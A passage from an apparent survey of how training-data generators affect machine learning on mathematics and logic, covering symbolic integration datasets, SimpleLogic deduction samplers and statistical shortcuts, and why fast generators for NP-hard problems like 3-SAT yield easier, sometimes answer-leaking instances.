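Some of the failures were on surprisingly simple problems. The model integrated 2x⁴² + 21 but not 2x⁴² + 22. For the constant −136, whose integral is −136x, it answered x² − x(x + 130) + 2x, which simplifies to −128x. When SAGGA was free to make any change, it found functions such as −2 sin(42/x), whose integral needs a special function, and others built on xˣ, which has no elementary integral. The model answered anyway, as Davis had predicted. For 1/(x⁴⁸(3x + 2)⁴⁹), it never finished writing its answer.

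Beam search keeps only a few candidates, so it might have missed correct answers to which the model assigned high probability. To check, Welleck and colleagues kept 500 candidates for problems of the form k₁ exp(k₂x). Where all 500 were wrong, the top one had an average probability of 0.94, and together they accounted for more than 99% of the total probability. Any correct answer outside the list must therefore have had a very low probability. Keeping 500 candidates did cut the failure rate on these problems from about 30% to 3%, but mostly by reaching correct answers to which the model had assigned very low probability, so the fault is in what the model learned. Welleck and colleagues suggest that even a huge training set contains too few examples of any one type, such as k₁ cos(k₂x), to force the model to learn the general rule.

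### Repeated expressions in training and test sets

Fragile models can still score well on held-out problems if those problems closely resemble the training data. One way to measure the resemblance is to replace every coefficient with the same symbol, so that 3 sin(5x) and 8 sin(2x) both become C sin(Cx), and then look for test expressions that also occur in the training set. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (Barket, England and Gerhard, 2023) reports the results of such a comparison by Piotrowski and colleagues in 2019. When constants and signs were ignored, 35% of the forward data, 75% of the backward data and 24% of the by-parts data were unique. The rest of the test problems matched problems in the training set. This is leakage between training and test data, and it differs from an answer leak because the problem itself need not reveal the answer.

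Twins could have inflated the accuracies, but they can't account for the high accuracies as a whole. With one guess, the models failed on 6.4% of forward test problems, 1.6% of backward ones and 3.2% of by-parts ones. In the worst case, every failure was on a problem without a twin. If the percentages of unique problems apply to these test sets, the accuracy on problems without a twin would then be 1 − 6.4/35, or about 82%, for forward data, 98% for backward data and 87% for by-parts data. Repetition could therefore have added up to about 12 points to the forward score and 10 to the by-parts score, but less than one to the backward score. This calculation doesn't cover looser resemblances, such as two problems that differ only because one has a sine where the other has a cosine.

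A twin in the training set doesn't guarantee success either. The model solved only one of the twin problems 26x⁴² and 88x⁴². High held-out accuracy mainly shows that a model handles problems with the generator's usual forms and numbers.

### Generators based on integration theory

Barket and colleagues set out to build training data with fewer repeats and better-balanced lengths. They began with Liouville's theorem, which says what an elementary integral must look like. If a function f has one, it can be written as

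∫f = v₀ + c₁ log(v₁) + … + cₘ log(vₘ),

where the c's are constants and the v's are made from the same ingredients as f. If f is a fraction made from x and log(x), for instance, so are the v's. The Risch algorithm uses this fact to find the integral or prove that no elementary one exists. A full description takes more than 100 pages, and no computer algebra system implements all of it.

The Risch generator runs parts of this algorithm on a problem that is only half specified. Suppose it draws the denominator (log(x) + 1)(log(x) − 3). It leaves the numerators unknown and writes the problem as

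a(x)/(log(x) + 1) + b(x)/(log(x) − 3).

The algorithm then calculates a certain polynomial from the numerators and denominators, and the problem has an elementary integral exactly when all the roots of that polynomial are constants. Here the roots are x·a(x) and x·b(x). The generator picks constants for them, say 2 and 5, which gives a(x) = 2/x and b(x) = 5/x. Combining the fractions gives the problem

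(7 log(x) − 1)/(x(log²(x) − 2 log(x) − 3)),

and its integral is 2 log(log(x) + 1) + 5 log(log(x) − 3). A random choice of numerator would usually have failed. With a(x) = 1, for example, the first root would be x, which isn't constant, and in fact 1/(log(x) + 1) has no elementary integral. A forward generator would have to discard that problem, whereas the Risch generator only ever makes problems with an answer.

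If the denominator has a repeated factor, the conditions leave one whole function free, and the generator can vary its length to adjust the lengths of the problem and answer. In a sample of 10,000 pairs, the two lengths were within ten tokens of each other in 86% of cases, compared with 29% for forward data, 9% for backward data and 65% for by-parts data. With coefficients masked, 97% of the expressions were unique. This figure isn't directly comparable with those for the older datasets, because they have tens of millions of pairs and repeats become more common as a dataset grows. A third of the sample also came from ordinary backward generation, which Barket and colleagues used for polynomials in a logarithm or exponential. Their implementation doesn't handle roots, and it works poorly on denominators such as log³(x) + x.

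Their next design, the Liouville generator, is simpler. Barket and colleagues admit that it looks like "a glorified version" of backward generation, because it draws an answer and differentiates it. But it draws answers in the form that Liouville's theorem prescribes, including the extra logarithms that ordinary backward data usually lack. For the earlier example of 1/log(x) + 1/log²(x), the generator starts from the same fraction, written as (log(x) + 1)/log²(x). It notes that log(x) is a factor of the denominator and adds the logarithm of that factor, log(log(x)), to the answer. Differentiating and putting everything over one denominator gives

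(log²(x) − log(x) − 2)/(x log³(x)),

which includes the missing 1/(x log(x)) term. The common denominator also tends to shorten the problem and lengthen the answer, which partly corrects the imbalance of backward data.

In a sample of 100,000 problems, no two were the same after masking. The problems still tend to be longer than their answers, and Barket and colleagues found that no generator covers the range of lengths between Liouville data and forward data. They also concede that the generator is very unlikely to produce disguised problems like Davis's.

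### Choosing a method instead of writing the answer

Barket and colleagues used these data to train a network that chooses which of Maple's 13 integration methods to use. Maple normally tries them in a fixed order until one works. A bad choice can waste time or lead to a clumsy answer, but it can't lead to a wrong integral because Maple still does the mathematics.

In *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines*, Barket, England and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict whether each integration method would succeed. The 1.5 million training problems came in equal numbers from six generators: the original three, the two new ones, and one based on substitution, which turns a known integral of f(x) into an integral of f(g(x))g′(x). Maple has hand-written checks for some methods, and the networks were more accurate than these checks. For Trager's method,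 the network was right 98.2% of the time and Maple's check 67.6%. The test problems came from the same six generators, so these are in-distribution accuracies. Some evidence suggests that the networks learned more than patterns specific to the generators. In the network for the Risch method, an absolute value in the problem strongly lowered the predicted chance of success. Experts confirmed that this makes sense, because nobody has proved that the algorithm works for absolute values.

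In the 2025 study, Barket and colleagues trained networks to pick the method that gives the most compact answer. They used a million problems from the six generators, after masking most of the numbers and removing any problems that then matched. They tested the networks on 70,000 held-out problems and, as an independent test, on 13,040 problems from Maple's own test suite, which Maplesoft has built up from unit tests, users' queries and bug reports.

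The researchers tried two designs on the same training data. In one, a separate classifier for each method predicted whether it would give the most compact answer. These classifiers did well on the held-out problems, but on Maple's suite the best of them barely beat Maple's fixed order. In the other design, the networks first predicted which methods would succeed and then ranked them. The best of these chose an optimal method for almost 90% of held-out problems and 73% of those in Maple's suite. For 80% of the suite, its answer was within 10% of the most compact one, compared with about 63% for Maple. Since the data was the same, the improvement came from changing what the networks predicted. Accuracy was still about 17 points lower on Maple's suite than on held-out problems, so even data from six generators, with repeats removed, did not match the problems that Maple's users and developers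 had collected.

### Predicting verified steps

AlphaIntegrator also leaves the calculation to exact software, but its network chooses each step of the solution. Ünsal and colleagues trained it on 42.5 million steps from the solutions of 4.9 million expressions. For the integral of cos(x + tan(2) + e), for example, the correct step is to substitute y for x + tan(2) + e, which leaves the integral of cos(y).

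On a new problem, the network proposes up to five actions at each step. The software discards any that are invalid, applies the others and passes the results back to the network, repeating until no integral sign remains. Every step is correct by construction, so the system either finds a valid integral or finds nothing, and avoids the confident wrong answers that both Davis and Welleck's group found in the direct model. Its rules also cover some special functions, which the direct model lacked.

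Ünsal and colleagues repeated Welleck and colleagues' coefficient tests with AlphaIntegrator. It failed on none of the cosine problems, while the direct model had failed on 20.7%. AlphaIntegrator also had lower failure rates than the direct model for sines (0.2% against 19.6%), k₁x⁴² (0.4% against 6.1%) and exponentials (6.2% against 20.8%). When a solved problem was multiplied by a constant, AlphaIntegrator failed in 0.1% of cases and the direct model in 5.8%. The failure rate for tangents fell much less, from 17.4% to 14.1%. The software does the division, so arithmetic errors can't explain the remaining failures on tangents. The network may be choosing the wrong rules, or the search may be running out of time.

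The tests behind the two sets of figures weren't identical. Ünsal and colleagues drew coefficients from 1 to 50, but the direct model's figures match those that Welleck and colleagues obtained with coefficients from 1 to 100. The direct model also had ten complete answers checked, while AlphaIntegrator could try up to five actions at every step. These differences are unlikely to explain the fall from about 20% to almost zero on sines and cosines, especially since removing the division that the direct model got wrong would be expected to cause such a fall.

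Ünsal and colleagues also gave 1,000 of their test problems to GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose language model from 2024, and it solved 65.5%. It usually chose a suitable method, then made sign or arithmetic errors in carrying it out. General-purpose models have since become far better at mathematics, so this result doesn't show how well current ones handle integration.

### A new study of the forward data

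Researchers still use the original datasets. In *Enhancing Transformer Representations of Symbolic ODE Expressions*, Fan, Prugel-Bennett and Middleton (September 2026) trained transformers on 500,000 examples from Lample and Charton's forward data. They describe the task as solving ordinary differential equations, but the equations have the form y′ = f(x), so solving them means integrating f.

They mainly tested whether it helps to tell the network where each symbol sits in the expression tree, in addition to its place in the sequence. This raised accuracy on held-out problems from 59.4% to 60.4%. They also added training examples made by swapping the two sides of additions and multiplications, so that 1 + 2x becomes 2x + 1, which raised accuracy to 62.4%. This training could reduce the dependence on the order of factors that Davis suspected, but measuring that dependence would require swapping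 the factors in the test problems too.

Fan and colleagues report that the gains carry over to two out-of-distribution test sets, on which their best model scored 67.0% and 64.6%. Both scores are higher than its in-distribution accuracy, which is unusual. The 67.0% is for Lample and Charton's original forward test set, which comes from the same generator as the training sample but has a different mix of expression sizes. The 64.6% is for by-parts problems, on which the forward-trained model of 2019 had already done well. Fan and colleagues did not test on backward problems, on which that model had done badly, so it is unknown whether either change narrows the gap between forward and backward data.

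## Logical deduction: sampling the rules first or the answers first

The forward and backward integration datasets differ in so many ways that it is hard to say exactly why a model trained on one fails on the other. Logical deduction allows a cleaner comparison. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020) reported that transformers can learn to draw conclusions from facts and rules written in English. Zhang and colleagues tested this claim on SimpleLogic, the small domain for which they had built a BERT that solves every problem.

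### SimpleLogic

A SimpleLogic problem consists of facts, if-then rules and a query, all about someone called Alice. Her possible properties come from a list of 150 adjectives, whose meanings don't matter. In one problem, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, there are 66 rules, and the query is whether she is dull. Three of the rules prove that she is: lonely → tame, tame → friendly, and friendly → dull. The answer is therefore true, and the reasoning depth is 3, the number of steps in the shallowest proof.

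Forward chaining solves any such problem. It applies every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until the query appears or nothing new follows. If the query never appears, the answer is false. In another problem, the only fact is that Alice is frail, and the query is whether she is disgusted. Forward chaining adds that she is helpless, broad-minded, impatient and long, then stops. Every rule that concludes she is disgusted, blushing, frantic, fancy or gifted requires her to have at least one of the other four properties. She starts with none of the five, so she can never gain any of them, and the answer is false.

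Each problem has 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and one to three conditions per rule. Depth ranges from 0, where the query is a fact, to 6. For false queries, depth is how far one must search before every possible proof has failed.

The hand-built BERT carries out forward chaining one step per layer. Its first layer turns each rule into a vector with four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a code for the adjective and a truth value. Always-true fillers take up any unused condition slots, and a fact becomes a rule whose conditions are all fillers. In every later layer, attention matches each condition with the conclusions that have the same code and copies their truth value. A condition that has a proof ends up with a value between 0.8 and 1, and one without a proof gets a value between 0 and 0.2. From the three values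 a, b and c, the layer then computes the truth of the conclusion as

10[ReLU(a + b + c − 2.3) − ReLU(a + b + c − 2.4)],

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Three proved conditions add up to at least 2.4, which gives 1. If even one lacks a proof, the sum is at most 2.2, which gives 0. A BERT with n layers can therefore solve every problem up to depth n − 2, and the standard 12-layer version can reach depth 10.

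### Two ways to sample the problems

Drawing evenly from all SimpleLogic problems would give a useless dataset, because over 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues wrote two other samplers.

Rule-Priority is a forward generator. It draws the numbers of adjectives, rules and facts uniformly from their ranges, then fills in the rules and facts at random. Finally, it picks a random query and finds the answer by forward chaining.

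Label-Priority is a backward generator. It arranges the adjectives in layers and labels each one true or false at random. Every adjective above the first layer gets a rule whose conditions are adjectives from the layer below with the same label. The true adjectives in the first layer become the facts, so every true adjective has a proof. It then adds random rules, but rejects any that would derive a false adjective from true ones, so no false adjective has a proof. The query's label is the answer, so the generator doesn't need a solver.

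Zhang and colleagues state that both samplers can produce every SimpleLogic problem. This is true of Rule-Priority, so missing coverage cannot explain the failures of a model trained on its data. The published Label-Priority algorithm misses some problems because it puts all facts in the first layer and gives every adjective it derives at least one rule whose conditions all lie in a single layer. It can never produce a problem where the only rule for proving some adjective combines a given fact with something that must itself be derived. Rule-Priority does produce such problems, and they may account for some of the failures of models trained on Label-Priority data and tested on Rule-Priority data.

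The researchers drew 560,000 problems from each sampler, with equal numbers at each depth, and trained BERT to answer true or false. They also trained it on a mixture of the two and tested it on LP*, a variant of Label-Priority that tends to give each query more alternative proofs. The table shows percent accuracy at each depth. Guessing would score about 50.

| Training data | Test data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
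|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
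| Both | LP* variant | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The model trained on Rule-Priority data handles shallow problems from either sampler, so it has learned something close to the first few steps of deduction, but by depth 6 it is barely better than guessing on Label-Priority problems. Adding Label-Priority data to the training set raised accuracy, but a small change to that sampler brought it back down to 55.2%.

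The model trained on Label-Priority data does worst at depth 2 and then improves, although deeper problems need more steps. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) observe in *Reasoning in Transformers* that false answers become more common with depth in these datasets. This may explain the improvement, because a model biased toward answering "false" would score higher on deep problems. The researchers also repeated the BERT experiment and found the same pattern. At depth 6, their model trained on Rule-Priority data scored 50.0% on Label-Priority problems, and their model trained on Label-Priority data scored 69.9% on Rule-Priority problems.

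### What the number of rules gives away

Adding a rule can make new conclusions provable but never makes a provable one unprovable. Problems with many rules are therefore more likely to have the answer "true". In Rule-Priority data, the answer is true for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues call any property that predicts the answer a statistical feature. Another is the average number of conditions per rule, with each fact counted as a rule of length one. Rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy, so a high average makes "true" less likely.

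These tendencies follow partly from logic, so they appear in data from nearly any sampler, but their strength depends on the sampler. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, measured them in their own versions of the two datasets. The number of rules whose conclusion is the query correlates at 0.49 with the answer "true" in Rule-Priority data, but only at 0.09 in Label-Priority data. For the number of facts, the correlation changes sign, from 0.12 to −0.17. A model that relies on these clues will make mistakes when the sampler changes.

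To check whether BERT uses the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues balanced the Rule-Priority data by discarding problems with the more common answer, so that half the answers are true at each number of rules up to 80. Discarding as few as possible would have left 6,822 problems with 38 rules but only 339 with 80, so they also kept the original proportions of small and large problems. This required sampling ten times as many problems, 5.6 million in all, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. Balancing up to 110 rules would have required sampling more than 100 times the original number.

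The model trained on ordinary Rule-Priority data scored 95.5% on depth-6 problems of the same kind but 88.3% on the balanced ones. The balanced problems were selected from the same sampler's output, so the drop is good evidence that BERT had been using the number of rules. Training on the balanced data instead raised depth-6 accuracy on Label-Priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, but the same model scored 94.4% on its own test set, so most of the gap remained.

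### Is learning to reason from data infeasible?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all the statistical features is computationally infeasible. They argue that the features are countless and that some may be too complicated for anyone to identify. Balancing the answers also requires more samples. If a fraction p of the problems with some property have the same answer, balancing them keeps only a fraction 2(1 − p), so one must sample 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many. Among Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, which requires at least 5.5 times as many samples. If the average rule length must also lie between 2.65 and 2.75, 97.5% are true and the factor is 20. Requiring exactly 58 rules as well raises these figures to 99.1% and 55.6. Each factor is a minimum, since other combinations could be more lopsided.

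Vompa and Tammet balance data by editing problems, whereas the earlier argument about resources assumes that problems are thrown away. To make a provable query unprovable, they remove rules or facts until every proof fails, and usually replace each removed rule with one that has the same conclusion but conditions that never hold. To make an unprovable query provable, they add a rule that completes a proof and delete another rule with the same conclusion. Each edited problem closely resembles its original but has the opposite answer. Adding the edited problems only doubles the dataset, yet it cuts the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.28 to 0.02 in Rule-Priority data. Rules that conclude the query still give some clue to the answer, though the correlation for them falls from 0.49 to 0.13.

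However, removing the clues did not make models learn deduction. Vompa and Tammet trained four versions of a small transformer to give only the answer, using Rule-Priority data with the edited problems included. Three barely beat guessing even on Rule-Priority problems, where they had scored about 88% to 92% without the edits. The fourth improved on Label-Priority problems, but only from 56.8% to 65.6%. The researchers suggest that a model which depends on shortcuts to reduce its loss has nothing left to learn from once they are gone. On this evidence, the main obstacle is discovering a multi-step procedure from true-or-false answers, more than balancing the data.

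*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect difficulty in training a model that is never wrong. Suppose a model must learn from random pairs of 50-digit binary numbers whether the rule is "greater than" or "greater than or equal to". The two rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens on average once in 2⁵⁰ pairs, so no realistic sample would distinguish them. György and colleagues also cite a 2023 demonstration by Guy Van den Broeck, one of the researchers behind SimpleLogic, that a transformer whose initial weights solve a logic problem exactly can lose that exactness when it trains on examples of the problem.

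Neither point rules out a model that is almost always right under both samplers. Zhang and colleagues tested only models that go straight from problem to answer, and later researchers changed what the model learns to write.

### Writing out the steps

Enström and colleagues tried two ways of training on proofs. In one, they trained BART, a text-generating transformer, to write a whole proof ending in "true" or "false". The gap remained. After training on Rule-Priority data, BART scored 84.5% on Rule-Priority problems and 75.2% on Label-Priority ones, both lower than BERT's scores in the same study. BART had not learned its own training distribution well, so the result is weak evidence against written proofs in general.

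In the other design, the model chooses one applicable rule at a time. A separate program applies the rule, adds the conclusion to the facts and returns the updated problem to the model. If the model picks a rule whose conditions don't hold, the program leaves the facts unchanged and prompts the model again. Accuracy was above 99.8% for every combination of training and test data, including Label-Priority training with Rule-Priority tests. The most common remaining error was writing a rule that wasn't in the problem, for instance by dropping a condition or replacing "fearless" with "courageous". The word substitution comes from BART's earlier training on ordinary English, where the two words are nearly interchangeable.

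György and colleagues got almost the same accuracy without the separate program. They trained a model on Rule-Priority problems with each step of forward chaining written out, followed by an updated list of facts. It scored 100% on Rule-Priority problems, to the precision reported, and 99.9% on Label-Priority ones. They think this works because the model has to learn single steps of forward chaining, whereas a model that answers directly must perform several steps inside its layers.

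With written steps, the accuracy of Vompa and Tammet's 8-layer model on Label-Priority problems rose from 56.8% to 81.1%. It reached 97.5% after they added the edited problems, let every part of the problem attend to every other part, and restored the feed-forward layers that their basic model omits. The table gives accuracies over depths 0 to 6 for models trained on Rule-Priority data. The studies used different models and versions of the data, so the best comparisons are within each study.

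| Study | What the model learns to write | Rule-Priority test | Label-Priority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enström and colleagues | Answer only | 98.5 | 84.7 |
| Enström and colleagues | Whole proof | 84.5 | 75.2 |
| Enström and colleagues | One step at a time, with a program | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| György and colleagues | All steps | 100 | 99.9 |
| Vompa and Tammet | Answer only | 87.9 | 56.8 |
| Vompa and Tammet | All steps | 95.4 | 81.1 |
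| Vompa and Tammet | All steps, with the other changes | 99.9 | 97.5 |

Written steps can therefore nearly close the gap, even though the training problems still contain all the statistical features. This is evidence against the broad reading of Zhang and colleagues' conclusion. Every repetition has supported their narrower claim that BERT trained on answers alone learns the features of its sampler.

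### Larger models and reinforcement learning

A larger model is not enough by itself. Vompa and Tammet trained models with 8, 16 and 32 layers to give only the answer, using the edited problems and two-way attention for all three. The models scored 65.6%, 53.9% and 61.6%, respectively, on Label-Priority problems.

Extra layers did help once training included written steps. The model learned to produce both a direct answer and a full solution for each problem. An attention mask kept each from seeing the other, so the direct answer could not copy from the steps, but both used the same weights. With 8 layers, the model answered 85.7% of Label-Priority problems correctly without writing out any steps. With 24 layers it reached 99.3%, and with 128 layers, 100.0%. So a transformer can learn to do this task without written steps from Rule-Priority data, although it needed many more layers than the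 hand-built BERT.

The deeper models did not learn a fully general form of forward chaining. On Label-Priority problems of depth 7 to 12, deeper than any in training, the 128-layer model's direct answers were right 93.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 78.0% when the problems could also have up to 60 adjectives instead of 30. Writing out the steps raised these figures to 98.3% and 83.0%.

General-purpose language models also depend on written steps. Vompa and Tammet gave SimpleLogic problems to several open models with about 30 billion parameters. Qwen 3 scored over 90% on both samplers' problems when it reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, the models scored near chance on Label-Priority problems from depth 2 onward.

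In reinforcement learning (RL), a model writes many solutions and is trained to favor those that earn a reward, such as the ones with correct answers. Vompa and Tammet took a model that already wrote out its steps and trained it further on Rule-Priority problems with GRPO, a standard RL method. Its accuracy on the other samplers' problems did not improve meaningfully, even when the reward also covered individual steps. After training with a second method, FlowRL, the model did worse on deep problems because it missed deductions it should have made.

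RL has done more on a related task. Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to prove conclusions from facts and rules in English. It learned first from the recorded steps of a search algorithm, then from RL. The share of problems for which it wrote an entirely correct proof rose from almost zero to 93.5%, with most of the improvement coming before RL. The study didn't test the model across generators, so it doesn't show whether RL removes a dependence on the sampler. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) suggests that the sampler still matters. It proves that, on a simplified chain-following task, rewarding correct answers can teach a step-by-step method, provided the training data contain enough easy examples.

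### Regularities that both samplers share

A cross-generator test can detect only a model's reliance on features that differ between the generators. Rule-Priority and Label-Priority use the same 150 adjectives, so a model could depend on those words and still pass. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Rule-Priority-style problems and written steps. The models did poorly when the test problems used symbols that had never appeared in training.

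The cause lies partly in how the output layer learns. It stores a vector for each symbol, and a symbol that is never the correct next token only ever gets pushed away from what the model is computing. All unused symbols receive nearly the same pushes. Lazić and colleagues prove that each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

1 − η(λ − r²p),

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero), r is the maximum length of the vectors that enter the output layer, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either symbol on the training data. Once the model has learned not to produce these symbols, p is close to zero, so the factor is below 1 and the vectors draw together. The same vectors also represent the symbols in the input, so the model can hardly tell one new name from another.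 Training on a wider variety of symbols, adding a mechanism for copying them from the problem, and freezing or regularly resetting the vectors together fixed the problem.

SimpleLogic also cannot state that something is false, so its premises can never contradict one another. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a benchmark for open-weight language models, most models followed plain chains of up to 128 deductions with almost no errors. But they often derived a confident answer from contradictory premises, and even models trained for reasoning were far from reliable at detecting the contradiction.

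## NP-hard problems: why fast generators produce easier problems

Forward chaining solves any SimpleLogic problem quickly, so correct labels are easy to compute. Many other problems have no known fast method, which makes them hard to label correctly. Yehuda and colleagues proved that a generator for an NP-hard problem can't be fast, always label correctly and be able to produce every case, unless NP = coNP, which is widely believed to be false.

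### Certificates

The standard example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", whose variables can be true or false. Each variable or negated variable in a clause is called a literal. An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if every clause has at least one true literal. The task is to say whether any satisfying assignment exists. In 3-SAT, each clause has three literals.

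If a formula has a satisfying assignment, showing that assignment proves the formula is satisfiable, since checking it takes one pass through the clauses. A short proof that can be checked quickly is called a certificate. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a certificate, and coNP is the class where every "no" has one. SAT is in NP, but nobody knows whether it is also in coNP. Trying all 2ⁿ assignments of n variables would prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, but the record would be far too long to count as a certificate.

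Some problems are in both NP and coNP, such as whether a given number has a prime factor below some bound. The number's list of prime factors can be used to verify either a yes or a no answer quickly, but finding the factors of a large number is so hard that widely used encryption relies on that difficulty.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it quickly without changing the answers. SAT and 3-SAT are NP-hard. If either were in coNP, every problem in NP would be too, and NP and coNP would be the same class. Most researchers believe they differ (NP ≠ coNP), and the theorem assumes this.

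### The generator's random bits as a proof

A generator computes a problem and its label from a string of random bits, and the same bits always produce the same output. Suppose that its labels are always correct and that it is fast, meaning that its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. It can't use more bits than it has time to read, so the length of the string is also at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

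Anyone who doubts the label of a generated problem can run the generator on the string of bits that produced it, check that the same problem comes out, and read off the label. The string is a certificate for both "yes" and "no" answers, so the generated problems lie in both NP and coNP (NP ∩ coNP).

If the generator could produce every 3-SAT formula, the bits used to produce each unsatisfiable formula would certify that it is unsatisfiable. 3-SAT would then be in coNP, and NP would equal coNP. So if NP ≠ coNP, there are formulas the generator can never produce. The same limit applies to translating formulas into problems the generator can produce. If a fast translation could do this for every formula and preserve the answer, the bits used to produce the translated problem would certify the answer to the original, and NP would again equal coNP.

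The proof requires only that the bits exist. Recovering them from the problem may be very hard, for example when a generator multiplies two large primes to produce a question about the factors. A generated problem is therefore "easier" in the sense that both answers have certificates, but it may still be difficult to solve.

At the other extreme, the generated problems can be trivial. Yehuda and colleagues give an example in which the first bit of every generated problem is the answer. This could happen if each SAT formula had an extra bit in front of it that had no bearing on whether the formula is satisfiable. The task would be as hard as before, because either bit could precede any formula. But if a generator happened to write 1 before satisfiable formulas and 0 before unsatisfiable ones, a model could score 100% on the generated data by reading only that bit.

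The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time, was refuted in October 2026. The refutation does not affect the conjecture that NP ≠ coNP, because the new running time reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) is still far above any polynomial.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to generators that give yes-or-no labels and cover every problem, not to those that produce only satisfiable formulas. A backward generator that picks an assignment and then draws clauses that the assignment satisfies can quickly produce every satisfiable formula, each with a solution. But if NP ≠ coNP, no fast generator can produce every unsatisfiable formula with a guaranteed label.

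The theorem also requires the generator to guarantee that its labels are correct. If a formula has 100 variables and 1,000 clauses drawn at random, the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸. A generator that labels every such formula unsatisfiable will almost never be wrong, but it has no proof for any of them. The theorem's proof fails for this generator because its random bits don't certify the labels. A model trained on such formulas may learn only to answer "unsatisfiable" when a formula has many clauses.

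The theorem also doesn't limit average performance. The missing problems could include most of those that people care about or hardly any of them, and a model trained on the generated problems might learn a method that works on the missing ones too. Yehuda and colleagues go further and conclude that machine learning can't solve computationally hard problems if it needs a dense, uniform sample of them for training. This conclusion applies only to methods that need such a sample, and the theorem doesn't show that a particular network does. The theorem doesn't cover training without given answers, as in some forms of reinforcement learning.

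The theorem is about what happens as problems grow. At 40 variables, a modern solver labels any formula in moments, so a forward generator can cover all formulas of that size. The restriction begins to matter when the solver becomes too slow and researchers look for a faster source of labels. Alfarano and colleagues designed their Lyapunov generator with the theorem's easier subset in mind.

### An experiment on database queries

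Yehuda and colleagues also ran an experiment on conjunctive query containment, an NP-hard problem about databases. A conjunctive query asks for everything that meets every condition in a list. The problem is to decide whether, on every possible database, the results of a first query are all among the results of a second. For example, "people who follow someone who follows them back" is contained in "people who follow someone". A "yes" answer has a certificate, which is a mapping from the second query's variables to the first's that turns each condition of the second query into a condition of the first.

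The researchers made a seed set of query pairs and labelled it with a theorem prover, which is slow. To get enough training data, they rewrote each pair in 99 ways that preserve the label, such as reordering the conditions of a query. A model trained on this data scored 94.2% on a test set from the same generator.

They then tested the model on two datasets made in other ways: all 537,477,120 pairs of small queries, and a balanced set of large pairs. Always answering "no" is right more than 90% of the time on the first set, so a model with an accuracy that would be impressive on balanced data could do worse than that. Yehuda and colleagues conclude that common ways of generating data produce biased datasets, which lead researchers to overestimate how accurate their models are.

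The experiment illustrates the theorem's practical side more than the theorem itself, because the researchers could have labelled any given small pair. But each label from the prover took a lot of computation, so they used each one for 100 pairs. This reduced the variety of the problems, since a dataset of 100,000 such pairs contains only 1,000 that differ in more than the way they are written.

### Planting a solution in a 3-SAT formula

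Planted 3-SAT shows how a generator able to produce every satisfiable formula can still reveal its answers. The generator picks an assignment A at random, then draws clauses and discards any that A violates. *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) notes that the resulting formula is satisfiable at any density (the number of clauses per variable). By contrast, formulas whose clauses are drawn without this filter are very likely satisfiable when the density is well below 4.26 and very likely unsatisfiable when it is well above, and the hardest ones lie near that value.

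A clause on three given variables has eight possible sign patterns. The generator discards the one that makes all three literals false under A. Across the other seven, each literal agrees with A four times and disagrees three times. At 4.26 clauses per variable, a variable occurs about 12.8 times on average, and about 7.3 of those occurrences agree with A while 5.5 disagree. This is an answer leak, because a solver can recover much of A by counting, without using logic. Setting each variable to true if it appears more often without "not" than with it, and to false otherwise, matches A on about 70% of the variables at this ratio and about 87% at 20 clauses per variable.

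The planted formulas also have a skewed distribution. If the generator draws m clauses independently from the N that A allows, a particular formula F appears with probability

P(F) = S(F) / (2ⁿ Nᵐ),

where S(F) is the number of assignments that satisfy it. Each of those assignments could have been A, and each would have led to F with the same probability. A formula with 1,000 solutions therefore appears 1,000 times as often as one of the same size with a single solution. For a model that has to name the planted assignment, the ideal target gives each of the S(F) solutions equal probability, so nothing distinguishes A from the rest.

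Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, calculate where the solutions lie. Let α be the fraction of variables on which an assignment agrees with A, and r the density. The expected number of solutions with agreement α grows like f(α)ⁿ, where

f(α) = α^(−α) (1 − α)^(−(1−α)) × [1 − (1 − α³)/7]^r.

The part before the multiplication sign reflects how many assignments have agreement α, and it is largest at one half. The part in square brackets is the chance that such an assignment satisfies one of the generator's clauses, and it always increases with α, so the product peaks above one half at every density. At a density of 4.26, the peak is near 0.76. Most solutions therefore resemble the planted one, and this bias gets stronger as clauses are added.

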